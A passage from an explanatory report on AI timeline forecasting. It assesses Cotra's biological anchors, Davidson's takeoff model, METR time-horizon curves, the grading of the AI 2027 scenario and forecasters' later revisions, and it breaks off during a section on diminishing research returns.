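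The three neural network anchors differ only in their horizon length, which is roughly how much experience it takes to tell whether a small change has made the network better or worse. This is almost immediate for a model that predicts the next word, but might take months for one learning to run a company. In round numbers that Yudkowsky takes from the report, the network performs 10¹⁶ operations for each second of experience and learns from 10¹³ examples. If each example lasts one second, training takes 10¹⁶ × 10¹³ = 10²⁹ FLOP. If each lasts a day, or about 10⁵ seconds, training takes 10³⁴ FLOP. The medians in the table are somewhat higher, after adjustments for evidence from existing machine-learning systems. Cotra called horizon length her largest source of uncertainty.

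The middle of the combined distribution is near 10³⁵ FLOP, in the medium-horizon range. Training OpenAI's GPT-3, the most advanced language model of 2020, took about 10²³ FLOP, or about a trillionth as much.

Cotra then projected how fast developers would close it. She expected spending on training to grow quickly until 2025, then double every two years until it reached 1 percent of the largest economy's output. The price of computing would halve about every 2.5 years, and algorithmic progress would halve the compute needed every two to three years, both up to a ceiling. Taking 2.5 years for algorithms, the growth in effective compute after 2025 is:

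2^(1/2) × 2^(1/2.5) × 2^(1/2.5) ≈ 2.5 times a year

At that rate, twelve orders of magnitude take about 31 years. The full model gave a similar timeline, with an 8 percent chance of a transformative model by 2030, 47 percent by 2050 and 78 percent by 2100. Cotra chose a round number, 2050, as her median to avoid suggesting too much precision. In 2022 she moved it to 2040.

*XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* put superforecasters' predictions from the 2022 tournament into Cotra's model, which then gave a 35 percent chance of transformative AI by 2070. When asked directly, the median superforecaster gave a much lower probability, 3.75 percent.

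### Letting AI speed up its own development

Cotra's growth rates did not depend on how capable AI became. In a 2023 report for Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson kept her distribution of training requirements but made the growth rates respond to progress. His model multiplies three quantities:

effective compute = software efficiency × FLOP per dollar × dollars spent

As AI improves, it takes over more of the research on software and chips, which makes the first two quantities grow faster. It also takes over more of the wider economy, which makes more money available for training.

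Davidson mainly wanted to know how long it would take to go from AI that could readily automate 20 percent of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to AI that could automate all of them. His best guess was that this would take 10,000 times as much effective compute, though he found anything from ten times to 100 million times plausible. A simple calculation without AI help on research gave eight years for the transition. Modeling investment more carefully lengthened this to 12 years, and allowing AI to automate research shortened it to five. When Davidson ran the model many times with inputs drawn from his ranges, the median was about three years, and 80 percent of the runs fell between 0.8 and 12.5 years.

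The median date for AGI in Davidson's model was 2043, ten years earlier than the 2053 he gives for Cotra's. Automated research accounts for only part of the difference. Davidson also allowed for higher spending on the largest training run, and for the possibility that developers could automate everything sooner by using enormous amounts of compute to run their systems.

### Checking the growth rates

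In 2025 John Crox compared the growth rates in both models with Epoch AI's data, and Scott Alexander discussed the results on Astral Codex Ten in February 2026. The modellers had assumed that effective compute, which combines physical compute and algorithmic progress, would grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. Physical compute alone grew 3.6-fold a year, and algorithmic progress contributed another 3.0-fold, compared with the 1.3-fold they had assumed.

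If the models used growth rates of 1.3-fold for algorithms and 3.6-fold overall, the rate for physical compute must have been about 2.8-fold. The table shows how long it takes to grow by twelve orders of magnitude at a constant rate, with each error corrected separately.

| Growth rates used | Effective compute, per year | Years needed | Date, starting in 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| As assumed | 3.6× | 21.6 | 2042 |
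| Physical compute corrected | 4.7× | 17.9 | 2038 |
| Algorithmic progress corrected | 8.3× | 13.1 | 2033 |
| Both corrected | 10.7× | 11.7 | 2032 |

The first date is earlier than Cotra's because her assumed growth rates fall after 2025. The error in algorithmic progress mattered most, since correcting it alone removes more than eight of the ten excess years in the table.

Cotra had warned that she spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main part of the model. Her main source was a 2020 study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, who retrained six image-recognition models released from 2012 to 2019 and measured how much compute each needed to match AlexNet, the best model of 2012. The compute needed had halved about every 16 months, a 1.7-fold gain in efficiency each year. Cotra assumed a slower halving time of two to three years, reasoning that researchers could work directly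 on a narrow benchmark but could not yet measure progress on a transformative model.

That adjustment accounts for only part of the error. With the unadjusted figure and the models' assumption about physical compute, a gain of twelve orders of magnitude would have taken about 18 years instead of 21.6. Alexander blames the rest on the choice of task. He argues that matching AlexNet was easy, so researchers had already made most of the available gains, while frontier systems still had a lot of room to improve. That can't be the whole explanation, because a later estimate of the halving time for image recognition was nine months. Davidson had less excuse than Cotra, because he noted in his report that software efficiency was doubling roughly once a year.

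According to Alexander, Davidson's model gives AGI in 2030 when Crox puts in Epoch AI's numbers. The growth rates account for only about half of the shift to an earlier date, moving full automation from about 2040 to late 2034 in Crox's calculation. The rest comes from Crox's estimate that the AI of 2024 could already automate 2.5 percent of AI research tasks, which lowers the compute required for full automation from 10³⁶ to 2 × 10³² FLOP. This estimate is much more debatable than the growth rates, because nobody has a good way to measure the share of research that AI can automate.

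Even the "observed" growth rate is partly an estimate, because researchers still disagree about algorithmic progress. In February 2026, Epoch AI put that progress at between twofold and 50-fold a year, with a best guess of tenfold. If physical compute also grows 3.6-fold a year, an increase of twelve orders of magnitude takes 14 years at the low end of the range and ends in 2034. At the best guess, it takes less than eight years and ends in 2028. At the high end, it would have ended in 2025. AGI did not appear then, so either that rate is too high or AGI takes more compute than Cotra's median.

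Crox's comparison tests only the projection of available compute. The estimate of how much compute AGI requires is still untested, and if it is wrong, the forecast date would be wrong even with the correct growth rate. The faster compute grows, the less such an error shifts the date. An error of three orders of magnitude shifts it by about three years at 10.7-fold growth a year, and by almost eight at the 2.5-fold rate that Cotra expected after 2025.

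### Whether the anchors mean anything

Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, objected to the whole method. He argued that the arrival of AGI depends on how much computing power is available, how much people know about building minds, and how much computing power AGI needs at each level of knowledge. Forecasters can plot the available computing power but know almost nothing about the other two. The brain's computing power is a poor guide to what AGI needs, he argued, because an AI would use computation differently. The brain also runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict AGI for the year when engineers could supply a computer with 20 watts.

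The comparison with power consumption is clever but slightly unfair. Supplying 20 watts was never an obstacle to AI, but a shortage of computing power was, as suggested by the decades in which Moravec found that the computing power available to AI programs barely grew. Computing power can therefore help date human-level AI even if the brain is a poor guide to the exact amount needed.

Yudkowsky also predicted that researchers would find methods that needed less compute well before 2050. Cotra's model already included algorithmic progress, but he thought a steady halving of the required compute every two or three years could not represent a real change of method. It implied, for example, that a network from before the transformer could match GPT-2 with only about twice GPT-2's compute. Gundlach and colleagues' experiments support his doubt, since the older type of network fell further behind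 the transformer as the targets became harder.

Whether Yudkowsky was right depends on what counts as a new method. Alexander finds no change of paradigm since 2020. He treats the reasoning models of 2024, which improve their answers by computing for longer, as a small change in the trend. Leading systems are still large neural networks trained by gradient descent, which adjusts the network step by step to reduce its errors. But Yudkowsky wrote that even a modest improvement within deep learning would upset the calculation if it cut the computing power needed by more than half in two years. At threefold progress a year, the computing power needed fell to a ninth in two years, so he was right on this point.

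His more specific guess was less successful. He suspected that the GPT design, scaled up to the size Cotra had in mind, would stop improving at about the level one would expect of GPT-4. Later models went far beyond GPT-4, and OpenAI's pretraining loss was still falling in 2026. Developers changed the design and the data along the way and added reinforcement learning, so nobody has strictly tested the guess, but it would have been a poor guide to the five years that followed.

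Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, defended the report by narrowing its purpose. He described it as a tool for informing timelines in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, and as a way of bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines in the title of another essay. His reasoning is that training one enormous model with 2020 methods is a brute-force route to AI, so its cost gives a rough upper limit on how long AI will take, which an early arrival would not contradict. However, Cotra also published probabilities, and her model gave AGI less than a 10 percent chance of arriving as soon as Alexander now expects. If it does arrive by 2030, those probabilities will score badly even though the upper limit held.

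### Whether a few guesses carried the result

The blogger Nostalgebraist argued that Cotra's elaborate model mostly restated the assumption that Moore's law would continue. If computing keeps getting cheaper for long enough, any requirement will become affordable, even replaying evolution. This objection now matters less than it seemed to, because most of the growth in training compute has come from higher spending rather than cheaper chips.

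Nostalgebraist's secondary complaint, which turned out to matter more, was that Cotra had put most of her effort into the anchors and very little into algorithmic progress. Her estimate of that progress rested mainly on one paper about image recognition. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra’s draft report on AI timelines* made a similar point about all her growth rates. It also noted that her distribution for the compute requirement spans more than 20 orders of magnitude.

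Marius Hobbhahn, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, judged the model overconfident because Cotra gave the compute requirement a very wide range but used single values for how fast chip prices would fall and algorithms would improve. With two more years of data than Cotra had, he also guessed that algorithmic progress would be faster than she assumed. Alexander thinks that if Cotra had used ranges for those two rates, she could have run a formal sensitivity analysis and found that algorithmic progress was crucial.

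Giving ranges would have helped, but probably not enough. The other evidence Cotra cited, a 2013 review of six fields by Katja Grace, suggested halving times of 13 to 36 months. Combined with the assumed growth in physical compute, those halving times give dates between about 2037 and 2042 for twelve orders of magnitude. Threefold progress a year means a halving every seven and a half months, well outside Grace's range. To include that rate, Cotra would have had to assume that progress could be far faster than anything researchers had measured.

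### What the miss says about the method

Alexander finds this encouraging, because he thinks the model's structure was sound and one bad input spoiled the answer. One critic disagreed in a 2026 reply, arguing that Yudkowsky had been right about the method. Multiplying rough estimates can work well, the critic wrote, because moderate errors partly cancel. Five estimates that are each off by a factor of two typically give a result that is off by less than a factor of five. But this fails if one of the estimates has no connection to the quantity being estimated, and averaging several such guesses does not help. The critic thought that an anchor made up mostly of the computation of nematodes should have cast doubt on the rest.

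Alexander answers that the extreme anchors cancel out. Removing all except the most plausible one, a human brain with a horizon of hours to days, barely changes the model's date, but this is not evidence that the remaining anchor is right.

His reason for preferring that anchor also seems mistaken. He rules out the short horizon because AI can already do most tasks that take people seconds, and he expects AGI to need to do tasks that take weeks or months. But Cotra's horizon length is how long a system waits for feedback during training, not the length of the tasks it can do afterwards. Language models learn mostly by predicting the next word, with almost immediate feedback, and can now complete tasks that take a person hours. If anything, this supports the short-horizon anchor of 10³² FLOP. That is nine orders of magnitude more than GPT-3's training used, and training compute growing 10.7-fold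 a year would reach it in about 2029.

The reply is right that Cotra went wrong on the growth of knowledge about how to build AI, which is where Yudkowsky said forecasters knew least. But the evidence doesn't justify treating the dispute as settled, as the reply does. Yudkowsky said that the anchors "would tell us very little about AGI arrival times", and said separately that he believed Cotra's dates were too late. Faster algorithmic progress supports his belief about the dates, but the question of how much the anchors tell us will stay open until someone builds AGI and others can see how much compute it took.

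For the same reason, the corrected date of 2030 does not yet show that the model was right. Alexander credits the model because 2030 matches what people now expect, but some of those people's forecasts, including AI 2027, build on Cotra's and Davidson's work. In June 2026, by contrast, the LEAP panel's median date for AGI was 2050, the same year Cotra chose in 2020.

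## Year-by-year scenarios and capability curves

Cotra's model produced a single date, and nobody can test its main assumption until AGI exists. When a scenario describes every year on the way to AGI, readers can start checking it much sooner by comparing each year with what happened. The best-known AI scenarios describe only two to five years in detail, which is too short to count as long-range, but forecasters use the results of these comparisons to adjust their dates for later developments.

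A detailed scenario is very likely to be wrong somewhere, because twenty independent claims that each have a 90 percent chance of coming true have only a 12 percent chance of all coming true. The claims that the scenario's ending depends on matter more than the others. An accurate figure for a company's revenue in 2026, for example, is only weak evidence that AI will do the company's research in 2027.

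### The 2021 essay

Daniel Kokotajlo, who later founded the AI Futures Project, wrote *What 2026 looks like* (Kokotajlo, 2021) fifteen months before the launch of ChatGPT. He wrote the most plausible account of 2022 he could, then wrote 2023 as if that account had come true, and continued in this way to 2026. He expected the real world to diverge quickly from the story.

| Year in the essay | What Kokotajlo described | What happened |
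|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Companies turn language models into chatbots | ChatGPT came out that November |
| 2023 | Hype peaks and the largest models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train | Hype grew and costs passed $100 million |
| 2024 | The US and China fight over chips, with export controls | The US restricted exports in late 2022 |
| 2024 | No much larger models, and the chip shortage eases | Some larger models, and the shortage got worse |
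| 2025 | Developers make models run longer before answering, not just bigger | Largely correct |
| 2025 | AI matches experts at Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation | Meta's Cicero did so in 2022, against people who did not know it was a machine |
| 2026 | AI assistants do useful work, without speeding up economic growth | Largely correct |

Kokotajlo's largest miss was his forecast that AI-driven persuasion and censorship would split the internet by 2026 into territories with separate ideologies and software. In Asterisk's *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (2026), he accepted that he was probably wrong, but added that the effect might be as large as he had feared without anyone noticing. That defense makes the forecast impossible to disprove, so it is fairer to count it as a miss.

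He was also only partly right about how developers would build useful agents. He expected them to train language models to play games. They did combine language models with reinforcement learning, but they trained them on mathematics, coding and web research instead.

One of Kokotajlo's errors came from Cotra, whose projections he used for his cost figures. He assumed that better algorithms would cut the compute needed to train a given model tenfold between 2020 and 2025. At a rate of threefold a year, the cut would have been about 240-fold. The story held up anyway, probably because it depended little on that figure. Kokotajlo told Asterisk that he had mostly asked what developers could obviously do next with existing technology, and that he was lucky to get the exact years right.

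Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* sums up the record of Kokotajlo's 2021 essay as "He got it all right", then lists several exceptions. That summary is too generous. Nobody can calculate a Brier score for the essay because Kokotajlo gave no probabilities, and the essay is famous partly because it did well. A panel of strangers judging every statement in it, as Armstrong's volunteers did for Kurzweil, would be better evidence than an interview with the forecaster. Still, few people in 2021 published forecasts that were as specific and as accurate.

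### Timing tasks by how long they take people

The 2021 essay has few numbers to plot. In 2025, Thomas Kwa and colleagues at METR published a curve that scenario writers could extend, which plots a measure called the time horizon. They assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software. The shortest were single decisions that take a person a few seconds, and the longest were programming and machine-learning problems that take a full working day or more. They timed skilled people who had not seen the problem before and, for most tasks, averaged the times of the successful attempts.

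In simplified form, the curve that METR fits to each model's results puts the chance of completing a task that takes a person time *t* at:

1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

Here *h* is the 50% time horizon, since the formula gives one half when *t* equals *h*. The parameter β determines how sharply the success rate falls as tasks get longer. If β is 1, a model with a 50% horizon of two hours has an 80% horizon of half an hour.

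The horizons grew exponentially when plotted against release dates. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. Version 1.1 of METR's measurements showed a faster trend than the first version. In April 2026, after switching to version 1.1, Kokotajlo estimated the current doubling time at four months, and his colleague Eli Lifland estimated it at four and a half.

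Small differences in the doubling time lead to very different forecasts over ten years. A one-hour horizon reaches about 85 working years after a decade if it doubles every 210 days, and about 70,000 if it doubles every 135 days. Neither number means much, because no one has done a task that takes 70,000 working years, and it is unclear whether any finite horizon corresponds to replacing a software engineer.

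Time horizons become hard to measure long before that. METR would have to pay skilled people for weeks to time a single attempt at a task that takes weeks. Without such tasks, a strong model passes nearly everything, leaving too few failures to estimate the task length at which its success rate falls to 50%. In January 2026 the longest reported 50% horizon was 4 hours 49 minutes, for Claude Opus 4.5. Cotra noted on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, that METR would need new tasks to measure even a 24-hour horizon. Adding tasks also changes the test, which may account for some of the difference between old and new measurements.

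Forecasters also disagree about the curve's shape. Some expect it to be superexponential, meaning that each doubling takes less time than the one before. If the next doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10 percent less time than the last, infinitely many doublings fit into 4 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 40 months. The curve then reaches even the most demanding requirement within 40 months, so the assumed shape largely determines the date. Existing data give this shape little support. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* compared several curves by how well each predicted data left out of the fit. For three of four measures, including the logarithm of the time horizon, two separate straight lines did best, which means that progress sped up once, around the arrival of reasoning models, and the doubling time did not shorten steadily.

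### Grading AI 2027

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) used the same method as the 2021 essay but added many more numbers. Co-author Lifland told the podcast AXRP in August 2026 that the team had found no good scenarios that followed events all the way through. In their scenario, a fictional company automates coding early in 2027, uses that to automate AI research, and has superintelligence by the end of the year.

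The authors considered 2027 the single most likely year for AGI. Their median forecasts were later, because AGI could arrive decades after 2027 but not decades before it. Events could therefore run somewhat slower than the scenario and still match those medians.

The overall pace of about 65 percent that the AI Futures Project reported in February 2026 combined very different results.

| Measure | AI 2027 | Result |
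|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (coding), mid-2025 | 85%, up from 72% | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's annualised revenue, late 2025 | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
| Leading company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| 80% time horizon for coding | depends on the curve used | 1.04 or 0.66 times the forecast pace |
| Computing power | steep growth | mostly on pace, except perhaps the largest training run |

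The time horizon has two results because the graph published with the scenario contained an error. The horizon grew at 0.66 times the pace of the curve on that graph. The project also compared it with a central curve from its April 2025 model, selected from those that reached full coding automation in March 2027, and found that it grew at 1.04 times the forecast pace. The second comparison is fairer to the model, but the first uses the curve that readers saw in 2025.

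Even the figure of 1.04 supports the forecast less than it seems to. The central curve reaches an 80% horizon of 120 hours, or about three working weeks, by the end of 2026. Todd thought in October that the actual horizon was on track to reach six hours by then, a twentieth of the forecast. A superexponential curve rises slowly at first and much faster later, so a good early match is weak evidence that the later part will hold.

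Overall progress ran at 58 to 84 percent of the scenario's pace, depending on how the project averaged its measures. The scenario automates coding about 1.75 years after publication. Dividing that time by the pace moves the automation of coding to about May 2027 at 84 percent and April 2028 at 58 percent, a difference of eleven months. The project also warned that growth in computing power and staff would probably slow, which would delay superintelligence further. Its simple adjustment put the arrival of superintelligence at mid-2029 at the latest, and allowing for the slowdown moved that to mid-2030.

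In August the project raised its estimate of the pace to between 70 and 90 percent, and calculated that at 75 percent, AI would fully automate coding in mid-2027. Revenue was well above the scenario's projection. By Todd's figures, AI 2027 projected that the largest company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

The written passages also had a mixed record. The project judged the early 2026 section, "Coding Automation", very accurate. It judged the mid-2026 section more of a miss, because China had not merged its AI projects into one national effort. The project had also expected the leading American company to be three to nine months ahead of its rivals, but the actual lead was at most about two months.

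The most damaging number in the February grading was for how much AI speeds up AI research, which drives the whole second half of the scenario. The blog Second Thoughts pointed out that, by the project's own estimate, the speed-up had reached only 17 percent of the forecast. Much of the 65 percent came from benchmark scores and data centres. The project blamed most of the shortfall on its lowered estimate of the starting level.

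### One forecaster's January list

Cotra now makes predictions one year at a time. In January 2026 she named an easier and a harder task in each of five fields, and gave AI about an 80 percent chance of doing each easier task by the end of the year and about a 20 percent chance of doing each harder one. In August she reviewed the list in *Hurtling through 2026* on Planned Obsolescence.

| Field | Easier task (80%) | By 13 August | Harder task (20%) | By 13 August |
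|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playing games | Play Pokémon as well as a ten-year-old | Done | Match a top player at Slay the Spire 2 | Not done |
| Logistics | Organise a child's birthday party | Unclear | Organise a wedding for 100 guests | Far off |
| Video | Make a coherent four-minute film | Close | Make a film that could pass for a festival entry | Not done |
| Designing games | Make a simple two-hour visual novel | Probably done | Make an excellent ten-hour text adventure | Not done |
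| Mathematics | Solve the year's hardest Olympiad problem | Done | Write a paper fit for a top journal | Ambiguous |

Cotra concluded that milestones were arriving 30 to 50 percent faster than she had predicted. She had expected AI to achieve about four of the easier tasks and one of the harder ones by December, so she based her conclusion on how many it had already achieved by August, not on the number of successes alone.

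If the predictions marked "probably" and "ambiguous" count as successes and nothing else changes, her Brier score for the ten predictions will be 0.22, only a little better than saying 50 percent throughout. If AI also manages the party and the four-minute film by December, the score will improve to 0.10. Both tasks are hard to judge, and the two AI models she used to help with the scoring disagreed about whether an AI had already organised a party.

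AI progress exceeded the forecasts most in mathematics but did not exceed them in logistics. Cotra noted that she had chosen tasks partly because they were easy to specify, and that such tasks tend to be easier for AI. She therefore did not think she should automatically raise her January estimates for more extreme events, such as the 10 percent chance that AI would almost fully automate AI research during 2026. Kokotajlo is more willing to extrapolate from early results, since his method stretches or shrinks the rest of the scenario to fit the observed pace.

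### How the authors' dates moved

The AI Futures Project forecasts several milestones that commentators often treat as one. An Automated Coder exists when the leading company would rather dismiss all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. A Superhuman AI Researcher must also choose research directions and interpret experiments so well that the company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. No company is likely to face either choice, so outsiders will have to infer when AI has reached these milestones.

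When AI 2027 came out, Lifland's median for a "superhuman coder", a slightly harder milestone than Automated Coder, was 2030. The scenario's model gave December 2028, but he distrusted it and chose a later date. According to the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), a new model released at the end of the year predicted full coding automation three to five years later than the old one did, largely because the authors now expected AI to speed up research less before coding was fully automated. The table shows the authors' median dates for an Automated Coder since then.

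| Forecast published | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Halstead |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 | – |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 | – |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 | January 2029 |

The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) attributes the first move towards earlier dates to new models keeping to the faster time horizon trend and to rapid growth in sales of coding agents. Claude Opus 4.6 also impressed Kokotajlo so much that he lowered his estimate of the 80% time horizon an Automated Coder would need from three years to one year.

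By August, Kokotajlo and his co-authors trusted time horizons less and preferred to extrapolate "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers. In the simplest version, uplift minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo put current uplift at 2, the doubling time at five months and the uplift of an Automated Coder at 20. Uplift minus one then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂ 19 ≈ 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months, so the Automated Coder would arrive in May 2028.

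The inputs are uncertain. Kokotajlo took 1.04, from a METR experiment, as roughly a lower bound for current uplift, while Anthropic's staff reported an average of 4. Starting from 1.04 moves the date to about spring 2030. The full model gave similar dates whether it was based on uplift, revenue or time horizons, and this agreement made Kokotajlo more confident. But the same people guessed the inputs for all three, and they acknowledged in the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that they might have leaned towards their existing views without noticing. Lifland's range shows the uncertainty better than a median does. He gave a 10 percent chance of an Automated Coder by June 2027 and a 10 percent chance that it would come after October 2070.

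Less than three months later, METR's assessment of Anthropic changed their minds. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at about 1.9 times their historical rate, and guessed that AI caused about 80 percent of the increase. On those figures, AI alone had raised the pace to 1 + 0.8 × 0.9 ≈ 1.7 times the historical rate. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that this was five months ahead of AI 2027. On 10 November all of them forecast that a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. In August even Kokotajlo, the most bullish, had given it only a 50 percent chance of arriving before 2029.

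Even with Kokotajlo's inputs, their August model had given less than a 4 percent chance that AI would be speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 or more in November. To update the forecast, they kept the model and discarded every simulated history that did not match the new estimate. In the remaining histories, the median date for a Superhuman AI Researcher was February 2027. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028.

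### Updating, overreacting or using the wrong model

Forecasters should change their dates when new evidence comes in, so frequent revisions are not a fault in themselves. If forecasters use their evidence well, other people should not be able to predict the direction of the next revision. The project moved its dates later in 2025 and earlier in 2026, and explained why each time. Three moves in a row towards earlier dates are only weak evidence that it reacted too slowly, because three coin tosses all match a quarter of the time.

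In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks the November change went in the right direction but came months late, because Anthropic and OpenAI had already been describing their internal pace. Mowshowitz also worries that some people are now overreacting, and puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50 percent. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) notes that a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds.

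The case for overreaction is that there is little data. METR said it would not be surprised if the true rate were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the historical one. *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, says that a public graph supports the 1.9 times estimate, but that there is much less public evidence for attributing 80 percent of the speedup to AI, because METR's published report left out confidential material. In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), dprkay redrew the graph and found that a one-off jump with Anthropic's Mythos models, followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate, also fits well. With the same 80 percent share, AI's contribution would be about 1.5 instead of 1.7. In a November 2026 comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the blogger Nostalgebraist suggested that Anthropic was merely getting, a year late, the boost that OpenAI got from reasoning training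 in 2024.

When AI 2027 came out, Lifland's median for a milestone slightly harder than an Automated Coder was 2030. He then moved to 2032 and back, and in August his median for an Automated Coder was January 2030. That these revisions mostly cancelled out suggests that he gave each new batch of evidence too much weight, or at least that one revision doesn't reliably predict the next.

The model may also have the wrong form, which would be a more serious problem. Discarding the simulations that don't match makes sense if November was a 1-in-25 surprise within a sound model, but not if the model is unsound. Suppose someone had thought beforehand that there was a 10 percent chance the model was badly wrong, and a 30 percent chance of such an acceleration if it was. After seeing the acceleration, they should raise the 10 percent to 0.03 ÷ (0.03 + 0.036), or about 45 percent. The authors looked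 for what had gone wrong but reached no firm conclusion.

Critics had also attacked the form of the earlier model, including titotal, who objected at length in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*. The AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* conceded important limitations and "a few outright errors", but argued that intuition combined with a model is still better than intuition alone. This argument is reasonable if readers treat the model's output as one rough input, as Lifland did when he chose a later date than the model gave, but it is a weaker defence of a precise median such as February 2027.

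Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, doubts that the curves describe real work. Naam compared them with OpenAI and Google figures for the length of task that AI completes 80 percent of the time inside those companies. Extrapolations of METR's horizon were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's, and those in AI 2027 were more than 110 times as long as either. The companies' tasks are messier than METR's, so the comparison does not show that METR measured its own tasks badly. But AI 2027 forecasts the replacement of real researchers, and the messy tasks are the relevant ones for that forecast.

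Some sceptics have made dated predictions too. *My AI Predictions for 2027* (2025) predicts that at the end of 2027 AI will still not be "meaningfully self-improving" and will not have fully automated AI research. The first prediction needs a definition of "meaningfully", since METR's estimate might already refute it. The second directly contradicts the AI Futures Project's current forecast. That forecast applies only if AI companies do not deliberately slow down. If they do, it will never resolve, but the sceptic's prediction can still come true.

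## How to measure diminishing returns in one domain

Forecasters who extend a capability curve for years assume that developers will keep getting progress from what they put in. That assumption weakens if returns diminish, meaning that each further unit of input (money, compute or researchers) produces less progress than the one before. Whether returns diminish in a domain depends on which input and which output the forecaster measures.

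Grace (2013) notes in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* that whenever progress slows by one measure, it speeds up by some other. In chess, doubling a program's speed doubles the number of positions it can examine. But by one estimate that Grace cites, a program must be six times as fast to look one move further ahead. Returns to speed are therefore constant when measured in positions examined, but steeply diminishing when measured in moves ahead.

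### Output against compute

The most direct method is to plot performance against compute. For language models, researchers usually summarise the result as a scaling law:

*L* = *E* + *k*·*C*^(−α)

Here *L* is the pretraining loss and *C* is the training compute. *E* is the loss that no amount of compute can remove, because text is partly unpredictable. The rest, *k*·*C*^(−α), is the reducible loss, and α determines how fast it falls as compute grows. The reducible loss has the same form as Wright's law, with compute in place of total output.

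If α is 0.05, ten times as much compute cuts the reducible loss by about 11 percent, since 10^(−0.05) ≈ 0.89. Halving the reducible loss takes 2^(1/0.05) = 2²⁰, or about a million, times as much compute. If training compute grows fivefold a year, that increase takes almost nine years.

Nobody can observe *E* directly, which is the weakness of this method. Suppose a developer wants to reduce a model's loss from 2.0 to 1.75. If *E* is 1.5, the developer has to halve the reducible loss, which takes a million times the compute. If *E* is 1.0, the developer has to remove only a quarter of the reducible loss, which takes about 300 times the compute. A small change in loss can also matter a great deal. Loss is an average per word or piece of a word, so lowering it by 0.1 makes a model about 22,000 times as likely to produce a given 100-word passage exactly, if each word is one piece.

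*The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) plots performance against compute in five other domains, including chess and Go, where Elo ratings measure playing strength.

| Domain | Gain from ten times the compute | Variation explained by compute | Data points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess programs | 242 Elo points | 88% | 31 |
| Go programs | 246 Elo points | 49% | 104 |
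| Temperature forecasts three days ahead | Error smaller by 0.33°F | 94% | 22 |
| Predicting how proteins fold | 6.7 points out of 100 | 87% | 5 |
| BP's exploratory offshore drilling | Success rate up 43 percentage points | 85% | 33 |

In all five, each fixed gain in performance required multiplying the compute. The reason is clearest in chess. If each player has ten possible moves, looking four moves ahead means evaluating 10,000 positions, and six ahead means a million. In weather forecasting, doubling the resolution in all three dimensions takes eight times the compute. The American weather agency's average error in three-day forecasts fell from 5.8 to 3.0 degrees between 1972 and 2017, while its computing power grew by almost half every year. If that growth had stopped, the forecasts would probably have improved much more slowly.

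Some of these figures are weak. Thompson and colleagues went through about 200 papers on protein folding and could extract the compute used for only five models. They dropped three of the four oil companies because the data were too sparse or unreliable. The BP figure also can't hold for long, since a success rate can rise by 43 points at most twice.

The share of progress that Thompson and colleagues attribute to compute is also doubtful. They attribute 88 percent of the variation in chess performance to compute, but Grace's noisy estimates suggest that hardware accounted for about half of the progress. Compute and algorithms improved over the same decades, so a regression that includes only compute attributes the effects of both to compute. Thompson and colleagues cite a study which found that a modern chess program could have played at Kasparov's level on a 1994 personal computer. They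 argue that engineers have shown by experiment that more compute improves performance, which is good evidence that compute matters but does not establish that it explains 88 percent of the variation.

Grace also describes experiments in which researchers gave the same Go program more and more computing power, and each doubling added fewer Elo points than the one before. The historical data fit a constant gain per doubling because they include new and better programs, so the field can keep improving at a steady rate even if returns diminish for every program. Forecasters who consider only the current method can therefore be much too pessimistic. In 1997 the astrophysicist Piet Hut said it might take a hundred years or more for a computer to beat people at Go. A new search method arrived in 2006, and ten years later the program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world.

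In the other domains Grace examined, gains from better algorithms were roughly 50 to 100 percent as large as gains from hardware. The largest number factored grew by about 5.5 digits a year for two decades, while computing power rose ten-thousand-fold. In machine learning, Grace found "steeply diminishing progress in percentage accuracy". That would have been badly wrong as a forecast, and AI Impacts later added a note that machine learning had sped up since 2013.

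### Research productivity

Plots of performance against compute leave out the people who do the research. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, measure what those people achieve:

research productivity = growth rate of output ÷ effective number of researchers

The effective number of researchers is usually calculated as total research spending divided by the wage of a highly educated worker. For computer chips, the output is the number of transistors on a chip, which doubled about every two years, or grew a steady 35 percent a year. Maintaining that rate took more than 18 times as many researchers by 2014 as in the early 1970s, so research productivity fell by a factor of 18, or 6.8 percent a year.

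The size of the fall depends heavily on which research counts as input, as the 2017 working paper version shows.

| Domain | Narrow count of research | Broader count of research |
|---|---|---|
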